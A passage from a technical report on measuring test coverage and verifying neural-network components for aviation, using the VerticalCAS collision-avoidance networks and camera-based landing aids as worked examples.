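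The result depended on choosing good input values. The list for one altitude input includes 399 and 400 feet, and 499 and 500, which lie on either side of thresholds in the program. A neural network has no such thresholds for a tester to read. Kuhn and colleagues also limit their argument to inputs with a small set of discrete values and to software whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. VerticalCAS has continuous inputs, and each result depends on the advisory from a second earlier.

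### A conflict that depends on three parameters

The structure of neural networks also gives reason to doubt that the interaction rule applies to them. A branch in conventional code usually tests one or two conditions, so those conditions alone can trigger a fault in it. In a VerticalCAS network, every unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, so an error can depend on more than two of them.

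The danger itself depends on three parameters. Suppose the intruder is 405 feet above in level flight, the ownship is climbing at 1,700 feet per minute and 14.5 seconds remain. The ownship will climb 411 feet and pass within about 6 feet of the intruder. The following tests cover all three pairs of bins in this encounter:

| Intruder's relative altitude | Ownship's vertical rate | τ | Separation without a manoeuvre |
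|---|---|---|---|
| 405 ft | 1,700 ft/min | 40.5 s | about 740 ft |
| 405 ft | −500 ft/min | 14.5 s | about 530 ft |
| −585 ft | 1,700 ft/min | 14.5 s | about 1,000 ft |

None of them comes near a collision. A network that failed to issue an advisory in the original encounter could pass all three.

In roughly 10,500 of the 192,000 bin combinations, the aircraft would pass within 100 feet of each other on their present courses. If testers choose their 6,000 pairwise tests without regard to danger, only about 330 will fall in those combinations, leaving 97% of them untested.

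Engineers can make pairwise tests cover some interactions among three or more parameters by adding a parameter for the vertical separation the aircraft would have at closest approach if neither manoeuvred. Collision courses then fall in particular bins of that parameter, and pairwise tests have to combine those bins with every vertical rate and every τ. This works only for interactions engineers already understand.

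The number of tests rises quickly as the groups get larger. With all five VerticalCAS parameters, covering every group of four takes at least 6.1 million tests, and covering groups of five takes the full grid of 55.3 million. The smallest test set that covers groups of four would try each encounter geometry with only one of the nine previous advisories, even though the previous advisory determines which network runs.

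### Evidence from learned models

Studies of learned models give partial support to testing conditions in small combinations. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) studied five image and language tasks, two of them from road driving (detecting objects and recognising traffic signs). For each task, they chose three ways of disturbing the input, such as blur, brightness and zoom, and applied each at six levels, including none, which gives 216 combinations. They measured the model's accuracy in the 91 combinations with at most two disturbances, fitted a statistical model to the results, and used it to predict accuracy with all three.

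Across all 216 combinations, including those used for fitting, more than 90% of the predictions were within 0.1 of the measured accuracy. In the most severe region, where every test involved three disturbances, the largest error in average accuracy was 0.109. The same approach worked with four disturbances. At least for these tasks, average accuracy in complex conditions can be predicted fairly well from accuracy in simpler ones.

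This finding is weaker than the interaction rule. Each measurement averages over many inputs, so an error that occurs only in one unusual three-way combination can disappear in the average. An uncertainty of 0.1 also means one input in ten, far too coarse for a collision-avoidance system. Arif and colleagues warn that the predictions may be wrong when a model has higher-order effects, and suggest adding some three-way tests where engineers suspect them.

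Cody and colleagues tested whether pairwise coverage of the training data predicts errors. They trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: which digit it shows, whether the digit contains a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and where the image falls on a map learned by another neural network. On digits rotated by 45 degrees, the classifier got 49% of images right when every pair of their factor values had appeared in training, and 18% when at least one pair had not. At 30 degrees the figures were 76% and 51%.

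This only partly answers an earlier criticism that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural inputs. Initial experiments without the learned map showed no relationship between coverage and errors. Rotation caused the errors, but the loop and ink factors barely change when a digit rotates. Coverage became informative only when the factors included one that reflected the cause. Similarly, measuring coverage of an ODD that omits icing cannot reveal a problem with ice.

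Some failures of road vehicles need more than two factors. A presentation at a workshop of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) contrasts a camera that missed a white truck against a bright sky (two factors) with sensors that missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of the car's angle, rain and the direction of the sun (at least three). *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* describes image sets for automated driving that cover all pairs of the domain's parameters and are still of manageable size. But an applicant who tested only pairs would have to assume that individual failures of learned models need only a few factors, which no study has yet shown.

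### Measuring the volume and density of the data

Other measures don't use bins and instead treat each test as a point in the parameter space. The simplest divides the volume of the tests' convex hull by the volume of the ODD. Eight VerticalCAS tests, one at each corner of the box formed by altitude, vertical rate and τ, score 100% because their hull fills the whole box, even though they fill only eight of the 192,000 bin combinations.

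Hirschle and colleagues (2024) examined this measure for machine learning in avionics. According to the DLR researchers' summary of that work, new tests inside the hull do not increase coverage, and the method scales poorly. In ten dimensions, the number of faces on a hull can grow with the fifth power of the number of points, so ten times as many tests can mean 100,000 times as many faces. A hull also includes any holes in the data. *Coverage Explorer (2023)*, a study of testing for systems that combine software with physical machinery, found that several smaller hulls fit the data more tightly than one.

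One remedy is to also measure the largest gap. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification (2026)* divides the space into Voronoi cells, each containing the points closer to one test than to any other. It reports the hull's share of the region of interest, the size of the largest cell relative to the hull, and how unequal the cells are, and advises considering all three together. For the eight corner tests, the hull's share is 100%, but each cell takes up an eighth of the space. The paper notes that no universal measure of this kind exists.

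Hirschle and colleagues also examined a measure that places a sphere around each test and counts the volume inside them. Engineers first have to decide how many feet of altitude are equivalent to a second of τ, then choose the radius. The result can exceed 100% if the measure counts overlapping volume twice or includes volume outside the ODD. Spheres also fill space less efficiently as the number of parameters grows. A sphere that just fits inside a box fills 52% of it in three dimensions, but only 0.25% in ten.

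The DLR researchers preferred kernel density estimation, which places a bell-shaped function around each test and adds the functions up. Regions with a low total have too few tests. The researchers reported that the method can locate these regions and showed promise for larger numbers of parameters.

The width of the bell matters as much as the width of a bin. Suppose the intruder is 100 feet above in half the tests and 100 feet below in the other half. If each bell has a standard deviation of 100 feet, the estimated density is highest at zero, where both aircraft are at the same altitude and nobody has run a test. With a standard deviation of 30 feet, the density at zero falls to less than 1% of its peak, and the gap is obvious. An applicant would therefore have to justify both the bell's width and the density that counts as too low.

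### Clustering recorded scenarios

Weissensteiner and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of scenarios for automated road vehicles by grouping similar ones, using an adapted form of k-means clustering with boundary conditions set in advance. In ordinary k-means, engineers choose the number of groups. The algorithm then assigns each scenario to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Testers can then run a few representatives of each group instead of every scenario.

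According to the DLR researchers, this method takes substantially fewer scenarios but does not account for interactions between parameters. Averages can also hide rare cases. If a group contains 990 encounters with 500 feet of separation and ten with 50 feet, its centre is at 495.5 feet, and a test there does not show how the component handles the ten near-collisions. The groups come from existing scenarios, so a condition missing from those scenarios is usually missing from the tests too.

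### Dividing the domain into small parts

In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes in Micro-Operational Design*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) proposed splitting a railway ODD into small sub-domains, called micro-ODDs, and testing them one by one. Their first example was a shunting locomotive moving between two tracks in a simulated freight yard in Munich, in sunny weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They divided the route into four scenarios, starting a new one wherever the track layout changed.

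They also simplified the obstacles. The locomotive has to stop for anything on its track, so they reasoned that it needs to detect an object but not identify it. They represented every obstacle as a cube, with edges from 0.5 to 3 metres in half-metre steps, and added a case with no cube. Testing eight variations of the scenarios with each of these seven cases took 56 runs.

The runs exposed several faults. The software detected cubes of up to almost 2 metres but missed larger ones, because its default settings did not group a larger cube's laser points into one object. A crude digital map made the locomotive stop for obstacles on the neighbouring track. With no obstacle present, the locomotive drove past its destination, because nobody had programmed it to stop there. The trial shows that small sub-domains are practical to test. It does not show how well they work for learned models, because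 the obstacle detector was a conventional algorithm, not a neural network.

Schäfer and Cichon suggest that using generic shapes could avoid having to prove completeness to the authorities, and mention aerospace as a possible application. A cube can replace an endless list of objects, but it represents a thin pole or a cable poorly. Dividing the ODD doesn't reduce the total number of conditions. An ODD with five kinds of weather, four times of day and 20 track layouts has 400 sub-domains, and the trial covered a small part of such a range.

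The main benefit is that an applicant can stop testing early. The applicant could limit a component's ODD to the sub-domains it has fully tested, use a monitor to keep the component within them, and extend the ODD later.

### Latin hypercube sampling

In Latin hypercube sampling, engineers choose N tests by dividing each parameter's range into N equal slices and using every slice exactly once, combining the slices of different parameters at random. Each parameter is then tested across its whole range, however many parameters there are. EASA and Collins Aerospace drew on the method in their ForMuLA report.

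Chance determines the combinations, so the DLR paper *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* describes the result as coverage "in expectation". With 192,000 tests for the three VerticalCAS parameters, each bin combination receives one test on average, but a typical sample leaves about 37% of them empty. Testers would need around 2.3 million tests to expect fewer than one empty combination. Chance can also produce strong correlations between parameters. If the highest vertical rates happen to be paired with the highest altitudes, every slice is still used exactly once, but the tests lie along a line.

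Random combination works better for pairs. For ten parameters with ten bins each, a Latin hypercube of 1,000 tests has more than a 90% chance of covering all 4,500 pairs. Testers can also count the empty bins or pairs afterwards and add tests for them.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What full coverage guarantees | Cost as parameters are added | Can it name the gap? | Fit with EASA's wording |
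|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | A test in every bin combination | Multiplies with each parameter | Yes, exactly | Strictest reading of "the whole ODD" in DM-08 |
| Pairwise | Every pair of bins occurs in some test | Grows slowly | Yes, for pairs only | Matches LM-16 for performance tests |
| Convex hull | Tests reach the outer limits | Hull becomes impractical to compute | No | Poor, because it ignores gaps inside |
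| Spheres | Every condition is within a set distance of a test, if overlaps count once | Number of spheres rises steeply | Only with a further search | Weak without a reason for the radius |
| Kernel density | Estimated density is above a chosen level everywhere | Modest computation, but more data | Yes, approximately | Useful support, but not proof of completeness |
| Clustering | Each group of known scenarios has a tested representative | Depends on the number of groups | No | Weak, because unrecorded conditions stay untested |
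| Small sub-domains | Depends on the measure used inside each one | Number of sub-domains multiplies | Yes, by sub-domain | Good if the ODD is limited to the tested parts |
| Latin hypercube | Every slice of each parameter, but not every combination | Testers choose the number of tests | Only with a separate count | Partial |

For a large ODD, engineers can combine a full grid over some parameters with pairwise coverage of all of them. Suppose they add seven parameters with ten bins each to altitude, vertical rate and τ. A full grid over all ten parameters would have 1.92 trillion combinations, but a full grid over the original three needs only 192,000 tests. Each test also needs a value for the other seven parameters, and by choosing those values systematically, engineers can cover every pair of bins in the whole ODD without extra tests.

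The full grid should contain the parameters that are linked by physics or that a hazard analysis shows to be dangerous together. Testing could still miss a failure that occurs only when a particular encounter geometry coincides with a particular kind of weather, because most of the 192,000 geometries would be tested in only one kind of weather.

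## What a covered bin shows about the component's behaviour

All of these measures count the tests that engineers have run, regardless of how the component behaved in them. A VerticalCAS network that output "clear of conflict" in every encounter could reach full coverage of the reduced grid without ever preventing a collision. An applicant therefore needs evidence beyond coverage to conclude that a component is safe.

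### From full coverage to safety

An applicant who argues that a component is safe throughout its ODD because tests cover the whole grid relies on seven claims:

1. The ODD includes every condition that affects the component.
2. The reduced grid keeps every bin combination in which a wrong output could do harm.
3. Every bin combination in the reduced grid contains at least one executed test.
4. The component passed all of these tests, and the testers judged them by a correct standard.
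5. The component does equally well at every other point in each bin combination.
6. Outputs that are right one at a time keep the aircraft safe over a whole encounter.
7. The component that flies is the one that the engineers tested.

A coverage ratio of one shows only that the required tests exist. The ratio can be one even if the ODD omits icing, a constraint excludes a real conflict, or a boundary between advisories runs through a bin.

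The standard for judging a test can also be wrong. Testers of VerticalCAS would normally compare the network's advisory with the score table, which Julian and Kochenderfer computed from a simplified model of how aircraft move. If the table contains a mistake and the network copies it, the network still passes the test.

Advisories that are each sensible on their own can also combine to produce a near mid-air collision (NMAC), as Julian and Kochenderfer found when they added a three-second pilot delay to their analysis.

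The DLR paper *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* describes coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and as a complement to evidence about the component's behaviour.

### How a fault can stay hidden during a test

To explain the gap, the DLR researchers use a model from conventional software testing that Jeffrey Voas turned into a practical technique in the early 1990s. In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, Voas and Miller list three things that must happen before a fault causes a visible failure. The input must make the program run the faulty code (execution), the code must leave a wrong value in the program's memory (infection), and that value must change the output (propagation). Voas's technique is called PIE, after the initials of these steps in reverse order.

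Suppose a program should give a warning when the intruder is less than 100 + 53.3τ feet above, but the programmer typed 100 + 50τ. A test at τ = 0 runs the faulty line, which returns the correct value of 100. A test with ten seconds left (τ = 10) and the intruder at 200 feet computes a limit of 600 feet instead of 633, but the program still correctly gives the warning because 200 is below both. With ten seconds left, only an intruder between 600 and 633 feet above exposes the fault.

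In the DLR researchers' comparison, covering a bin meets the first condition but does not show whether the other two are met. Even this overstates what coverage shows, because the test at τ = 0 ran the faulty line, whereas a test in a bin combination may fall well away from the part of it where the network goes wrong.

Errors can be masked in ways particular to neural networks. A hidden unit replaces every negative result with zero, so a faulty weight that turns −1 into −3 does not change the unit's output. The system then uses only the best of the network's nine output scores, so all nine can be wrong without changing the advisory. Judging each encounter by whether it ends in an NMAC misses still more errors, because the system may correct a wrong advisory a second later.

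Voas and Miller use the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs as a rough guide to how easily faults survive random testing. The higher the ratio, the more easily they survive. One VerticalCAS network has about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> possible inputs and nine possible advisories, so its ratio is very high. Voas and Miller recommend that a program reveal more of its internal values to testers. VerticalCAS testers can see more with no extra work by looking at the scores as well as the advisory. If "climb" leads by 0.5 in the table but by only 0.01 in the network, the advisory is still right, but a slightly larger error could have changed it. Testers should compare these leads and not the raw scores, because Julian and Kochenderfer trained the networks to tolerate score errors that don't change the advisory.

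### How many tests each bin combination needs

A single passing test in a bin combination is weak evidence about the other points in it. Testers can strengthen it by drawing many points at random. If the component fails at a share p of the points, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a thousand, testers need

0.999<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

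which gives n = 2,995. For all 76,416 bin combinations in the reduced grid, that makes about 229 million tests without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out in each bin combination | Tests in each | Tests in total | Time to run the network alone | Time to simulate a one-minute encounter per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 23 million | 23 seconds | 43 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 229 million | 4 minutes | 435 years |
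| 1 in a million | 3 million | 229 billion | 2.7 days | 435,000 years |

The times assume one computer that runs the network a million times a second, about the speed Jia and Rinard measured, and simulates flight in real time. The number of tests is therefore manageable if testers only compare advisories with the table. It becomes an obstacle when each test needs a flight simulator, although engineers can spread the work over many machines or use simple equations of motion that run much faster than real time.

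The 95% applies to each bin combination separately. If the component failed at one point in a thousand in every combination, about 3,800 of the 76,416 combinations would pass all their tests by luck. To be 95% confident about all of them together, testers need about 14,200 tests in each, or 1.1 billion in total.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which the rows in the DLR trial's database were not, and that none of them fail. If one fails, retraining changes weights throughout the network, so all 229 million tests have to start again. Engineers can avoid this by leaving the network unchanged and storing a correction for the failed point, as the DLR group did in its correction table, but this fixes only that point.

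### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation's strictest target is that a catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of a flight control system, should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, find this reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and an airliner has many systems that could cause one.

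They also point out that the requirement excludes software faults. Regulators accept evidence that developers followed a demanding process, such as DO-178C, instead of a measured failure rate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why nobody can measure such a rate by testing. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a single copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies.

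Correcting faults during testing doesn't help much, because the bugs that remain are the ones that show up least often. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from an experiment in which testers had removed six bugs from a program. They estimated that the program would reach the target once 23 bugs were removed, but that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion from the other direction, by asking what a tester may believe after a period without failures. If the tester starts with no opinion about the system and sees no failure in t<sub>0</sub> hours, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

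t<sub>0</sub> / (t + t<sub>0</sub>)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 hours without one. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the tester must first see a billion. A tester who starts out confident needs fewer hours but must have evidence for that confidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found none strong enough. For example, a development method that has succeeded in all of n earlier projects should succeed in the next with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten projects.

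Part of this argument does not apply to a small neural network. Butler and Finelli assumed that a test takes as long as the real operation, typically a tenth of a second, but they concede that testers could reach the target for a system that is slow in operation and runs very quickly in tests. VerticalCAS needs one network run per second in flight, and a processor can do about a million per second. The 36 trillion runs in ten billion flight hours would take about 14 months on one processor, or a few days on a hundred.

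But faster testing doesn't remove the other sources of doubt. Returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the limit was now trust in the test equipment and in the standard used to judge the results. For VerticalCAS, this means the 36 trillion inputs would have to occur in the same proportions as in real traffic, including situations so rare that nobody has recorded one, and the score table would have to be right to within one error in trillions.

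Early machine-learning components will have easier targets, because EASA intends to accept only those below DAL B for now. Failures with "major" effects, the kind associated with DAL C, are usually limited to about one in 100,000 flight hours. Testers can support the claim that a component meets this limit with 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 computers can simulate in real time in about four months.

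### The component's share of the target

A component may not have to meet the system's target alone. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers derive a computer's requirement from an analysis of the whole system. They also distinguish a failure rate per hour from a probability of failure on demand, which suits equipment that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as collision-avoidance equipment.

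Suppose controllers and pilots fail to keep two aircraft off a collision course once in ten million flight hours. If VerticalCAS then fails in 1% of these encounters, the combined failure rate is one in a billion flight hours. Testers can show with 95% confidence that VerticalCAS fails less than 1% of the time if it handles 299 encounters drawn from realistic emergencies without a failure.

The same reasoning gives a much stricter requirement for harmless encounters, because the component can cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened. If an aircraft passes another at a safe distance once in ten flight hours, VerticalCAS may turn no more than one such pass in 100 million into a collision. Showing this takes about 300 million tests without a failure. The DLR researchers removed these harmless encounters from the grid when they excluded aircraft that are moving apart.

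Engineers can also run several versions of a component and combine their outputs by voting, but the gain depends on whether the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they are not, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Testing can't establish whether failures are independent. In another of their examples, two versions fail together a thousand times more often than independence predicts, and testers who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure.

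The evidence is against independent failures. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason: some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers go wrong in the same places. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still find clear evidence of some improvement over a single version. Several networks trained on the same score table would probably share more errors than separately written programs, because they would copy the same mistakes in the table and be least reliable near the same boundaries between advisories.

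### How a verifier checks every point in a box

Tests check only individual inputs, but a verifier calculates limits on what the network can output anywhere in a box of inputs. If these limits rule out every wrong advisory, the engineers have a proof for the whole box, including the points nobody tested.

A very small network shows how this works. Let x be the intruder's position within a 30-foot altitude bin, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Two hidden units compute max(0, x) and max(0, 1 − x), and the lead of "descend" over "climb" is

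m = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x) − 0.5

The verifier starts with the range of each unit, which is 0 to 1, so m lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The network would advise "climb" if m were negative, so this range does not rule that out. The verifier then divides the bin into four. In the lowest quarter, the first unit is between 0 and 0.25 and the second between 0.75 and 1, so m is at least 0.25. It is at least 0.25 in the other quarters too, which proves that the network advises "descend" throughout the bin.

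In fact m is 0.5 everywhere, because x and 1 − x always add up to 1. The first estimate was too wide because it allowed both units to be zero at once, which cannot happen for any x. Better tools keep each unit's formula, not only its range, and would find the exact answer here without cutting. Reluval, which Julian and Kochenderfer used, works this way.

The comparison with zero is the hard part. If a unit has the same sign throughout the box, the tool can treat it as an ordinary sum. If its sign changes inside the box, the tool may have to consider both cases separately. With k such units there are up to 2<sup>k</sup> cases, which for 300 units is a 91-digit number. Practical tools avoid most of these cases, but nobody can guarantee in advance that a tool will answer a given question in a reasonable time.

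### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) made it practical to verify networks with 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as earlier methods could handle, with a tool called *Reluplex*. They tried it on 45 networks of that size for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which issues left and right turn advisories.

Reluplex searches the box for an input that violates a stated property. If there is none, the property holds throughout the box. Splitting about 10% of the units into cases was often enough to settle the rest.

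| Property | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching | Proved for all 42 networks checked | 8 hours |
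| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the network advises only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by the one network checked | 11 hours |

The violation in the last row was a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, and the team planned to remove it by retraining.

All these properties concern a single advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer instead proved that following the VerticalCAS networks' advisories keeps the aircraft apart over a whole encounter. They used Reluval to list the advisories possible in each box, which took 52.5 million queries. Starting with all the boxes at 40 seconds before closest approach, they calculated where the aircraft could be one second later under every advisory listed for each box. They repeated this for each second, adding intruders that appear from above or below, and checked whether any box containing an NMAC had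 become reachable.

Julian and Kochenderfer found no near mid-air collision (NMAC) in any reachable box at τ = 0. They continued the calculation because an intruder can stay close after that. After another 29 seconds, the set of reachable boxes stopped changing and still contained no NMAC, which extends the proof to all later times. They treat every advisory that is possible somewhere in a box as possible everywhere in it, so their method can fail to prove a safe system safe, but it can't prove an unsafe one safe as long as its assumptions hold.

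For ACAS Xu, the answer to a similar question was worse, because the networks could let aircraft collide. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions. They divided all the states with less than 500 feet of horizontal separation into small sets and calculated which states could lead to each set one second earlier, given the networks' advisories. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where encounters begin. To make the calculation manageable, they rounded the aircraft's relative position, speeds and heading and calculated the networks' inputs from the rounded values, whereas Jia and Rinard had rounded the inputs directly. Where the rounded system was unsafe, Bak and Tran used finer rounding until they found encounters in which the original,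 unrounded system also let the aircraft collide.

The researchers' assumptions all favoured the networks. The intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the ownship obeyed every advisory at once. Collisions were still possible, even though the networks belonged to the same early prototype that had passed Reluplex's check on intruders directly ahead. The researchers proved the rounded system safe only after restricting the ownship's speed.

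Julian and Kochenderfer had proved HorizontalCAS, their system for turns, safe under assumptions that make the problem much easier. They fixed the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, while Bak and Tran allowed 100 to 1,200 for the ownship and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. When Julian and Kochenderfer made the two speeds equal, their proof failed too.

### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

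Researchers compare neural-network verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on seven tools and 25 sets of problems, including the ACAS Xu networks. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. No tool may run for more than six hours in total on one set.

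The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits with linear formulas on a graphics processor. When the limits are too loose, it divides the problem into cases. It accepts many kinds of network, including those with the transformer architecture used in language models. But Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem". For larger networks, the tool NNV offers a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so a result from a verification tool is not always a proof.

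Closed-loop proofs, which include the motion of the aircraft, are less mature. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) reported that three established tools could not analyse a VerticalCAS benchmark in closed loop, and that two of them could only search it for failures by simulation. The paper's own method could analyse it, partly because it showed that five of the nine networks were never used over a large part of the domain.

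*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* avoids much of the difficulty by separating the two problems. Researchers prove once, from the equations of motion, which actions keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, and a verifier then checks that the network never outputs any other action. The verifier doesn't need to simulate motion, and the result has no time limit. The researchers used this method to find the thousands of regions with unsafe advisories in the larger VerticalCAS networks.

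In 2026, the DLR group did not need a verifier to check its own networks against the score table, because the system rounds its inputs to the table's points.

### What a proof depends on

A proof shows only that the component satisfies the property the engineers chose, which may not ensure safety. The ACAS Xu prototype satisfied a sensible rule about turning away from an intruder ahead but still allowed collisions. A property can also be too strict. Reluplex found that 35 networks violated the rule about the worst score, but the team later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks favour repeating the previous advisory. Julian and colleagues noted in 2019 that tools could check properties rapidly, but researchers still had to develop the properties that ensure safe operation.

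The model of the aircraft must also cover everything real aircraft do. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof holds as long as the pilot's acceleration stays within 5 feet per second squared of its expected value. For all the climb and descend advisories, this range is wider than the one used to compute the score table. For "clear of conflict" it is narrower, with accelerations up to 8 feet per second squared in the proof and up to 10.7 in the table. A pilot with no advisory to follow can therefore manoeuvre harder than the proof covers.

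The proof also has to match the ODD. This one covers up to 40 seconds before closest approach and vertical rates up to 2,500 feet per minute, while the DLR trial's ODD extends to 60 seconds and 3,200 feet per minute. An applicant could not use the proof for the parts of the ODD it does not cover.

Rounding can also undermine a proof. Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates, without a guarantee that this never leads to a wrong answer. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, accounts for rounding. But the aircraft's computer may round differently from the one used for the proof, so engineers have to verify the network in the form in which it will run.

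Finally, the network must have few enough inputs. Listing the advisories took 5.5 hours of processor time for VerticalCAS and 227 hours for HorizontalCAS, which needs 74 million boxes. Restoring the intruder's vertical rate as an input to VerticalCAS, with as many divisions as the ownship's rate has, would multiply the time by 43, to about ten days. Ten days is practical, but a few more inputs at that resolution would take too long, and a camera image has many thousands of inputs.

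In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such proof at the time. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false, so an assessor still has no statistics on how far to trust a proof.

### Combining proofs, tests and deliberate faults

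Engineers can use a verifier to sort the bin combinations before testing. At Julian and Kochenderfer's speed, a verifier would take about 40 minutes to list the possible advisories for all nine networks in the 76,416 combinations, though the DLR boxes are larger and would take longer each. In each combination there are three possible results:

- The network can issue only one advisory, and that advisory is safe throughout the box. The engineers need no further tests of the network there.
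- The verifier finds an unsafe advisory, which the engineers have to correct.
- The verifier reaches no conclusion, for example because a boundary between advisories crosses the box. The engineers divide the box further or test it heavily.

If 10% of the combinations remain undecided, it takes about 23 million tests to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand in each of them, compared with 229 million for all the combinations.

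Where a combination has a proof, coverage is not needed to check the network's own behaviour, because a proof for the whole box already includes any point a tester could choose. The DLR researchers' statement that coverage is necessary is too strong in that respect. Tests are still needed for what the proof leaves out, such as sensors, the pilot's response and the flight computer.

Tests can also limit the risk from an incorrect proof. Suppose engineers accept a 1% chance that a proof contains an error or doesn't apply to the real aircraft. If separate tests show that the failure rate in that case would be below one in a thousand, the overall rate is below 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. This works only if the tests don't share the proof's mistakes, as they would if the proof and the test simulator both assumed that an intruder aircraft flies level.

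Katz, Julian and colleagues also combined the two approaches when they calculated upper limits on the probability of an NMAC, using both a verifier's results and probabilities for how the aircraft move. Such a limit can account for a rare, violent manoeuvre that would make a strict proof fail.

The DLR researchers suggest strengthening the evidence in each bin combination with mutation or fault injection, drawing on Voas's model. In mutation testing, engineers alter a program and check whether their tests detect the change. Voas and Miller make small changes to a line of code to estimate the chance that a fault produces a wrong value. If the altered line gives a different result in 345 of 1,000 executions, the estimate is 0.345. They also change a stored value during execution to estimate the chance that a wrong value reaches the output. If the output changes in 3 of 10 attempts, the estimate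 is 0.3.

These estimates can reduce the number of tests needed. If experiments show that almost any fault would make at least 1% of the points in a bin combination fail, 299 passing tests, rather than 2,995, are enough to make a remaining fault unlikely. Voas and Miller call this a "squeeze play", because the program's design makes faults that affect few points unlikely and testing finds those that affect many.

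The DLR team has not yet tried this, and the method doesn't transfer easily to neural networks. Voas and Miller's calculation assumes a single fault that is equally likely to be anywhere in the code. A VerticalCAS network's errors come from training and are spread over 2,934 weights. Changing one weight would probably shift advisories in many bin combinations, and tests would detect that far more easily than a small pocket of wrong advisories in a single combination.

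A more realistic method is to put errors into the score table inside one bin combination, retrain the network on it, and check whether the tests there detect them. Retraining one VerticalCAS network takes about 30 minutes, so doing this for each of the 76,416 combinations would take over four years on one machine. Engineers could reduce the time by planting errors in many widely separated combinations before each retraining, or by checking only a random sample.

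## Camera inputs, learned representations and simulated data

VerticalCAS is an easy case for a coverage claim because its ODD parameters are also its networks' inputs. Testers fill an empty bin combination by choosing an altitude, a vertical rate and a time to closest approach, which fully specify the test input. For a camera-based component, engineers describe the ODD by distance, viewing angle, light and weather, but the network receives pixels. Two images with the same ODD values can look quite different, and the network can be right about one and wrong about the other.

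### One bin combination, countless images

Daedalean, the company behind PilotEye, also built a landing aid and studied it with the FAA. One neural network finds the runway in a camera image, and a second works out the runway's outline from a crop of 128 × 128 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the second network has 49,152 inputs, compared with three in a VerticalCAS network. With 256 levels per colour, there are about 10<sup>118,370</sup> possible crops. Nearly all are noise, but those that show a runway are still too numerous to list.

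In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), the operating conditions have 16 parameters. Six describe the aircraft's position and attitude, and the others cover the sun, weather, season, runway lights, and the runway and its surroundings. Dividing each parameter into three bins would give 43 million combinations, and the project's 200,000 real images could cover at most 0.5% of them.

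The team calculated a coverage ratio only for the aircraft's position. With ten intervals per parameter, the grid had 1,000 combinations, and about 700 contained images. Most of the empty combinations represented situations that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach from far to one side.

A filled combination contained nearly 300 images on average, but the camera recorded six images a second, so they could all come from 50 seconds of one approach. All the real data came from 14 airports. A combination can therefore count as covered even if it has been tested with only one runway, season and kind of terrain.

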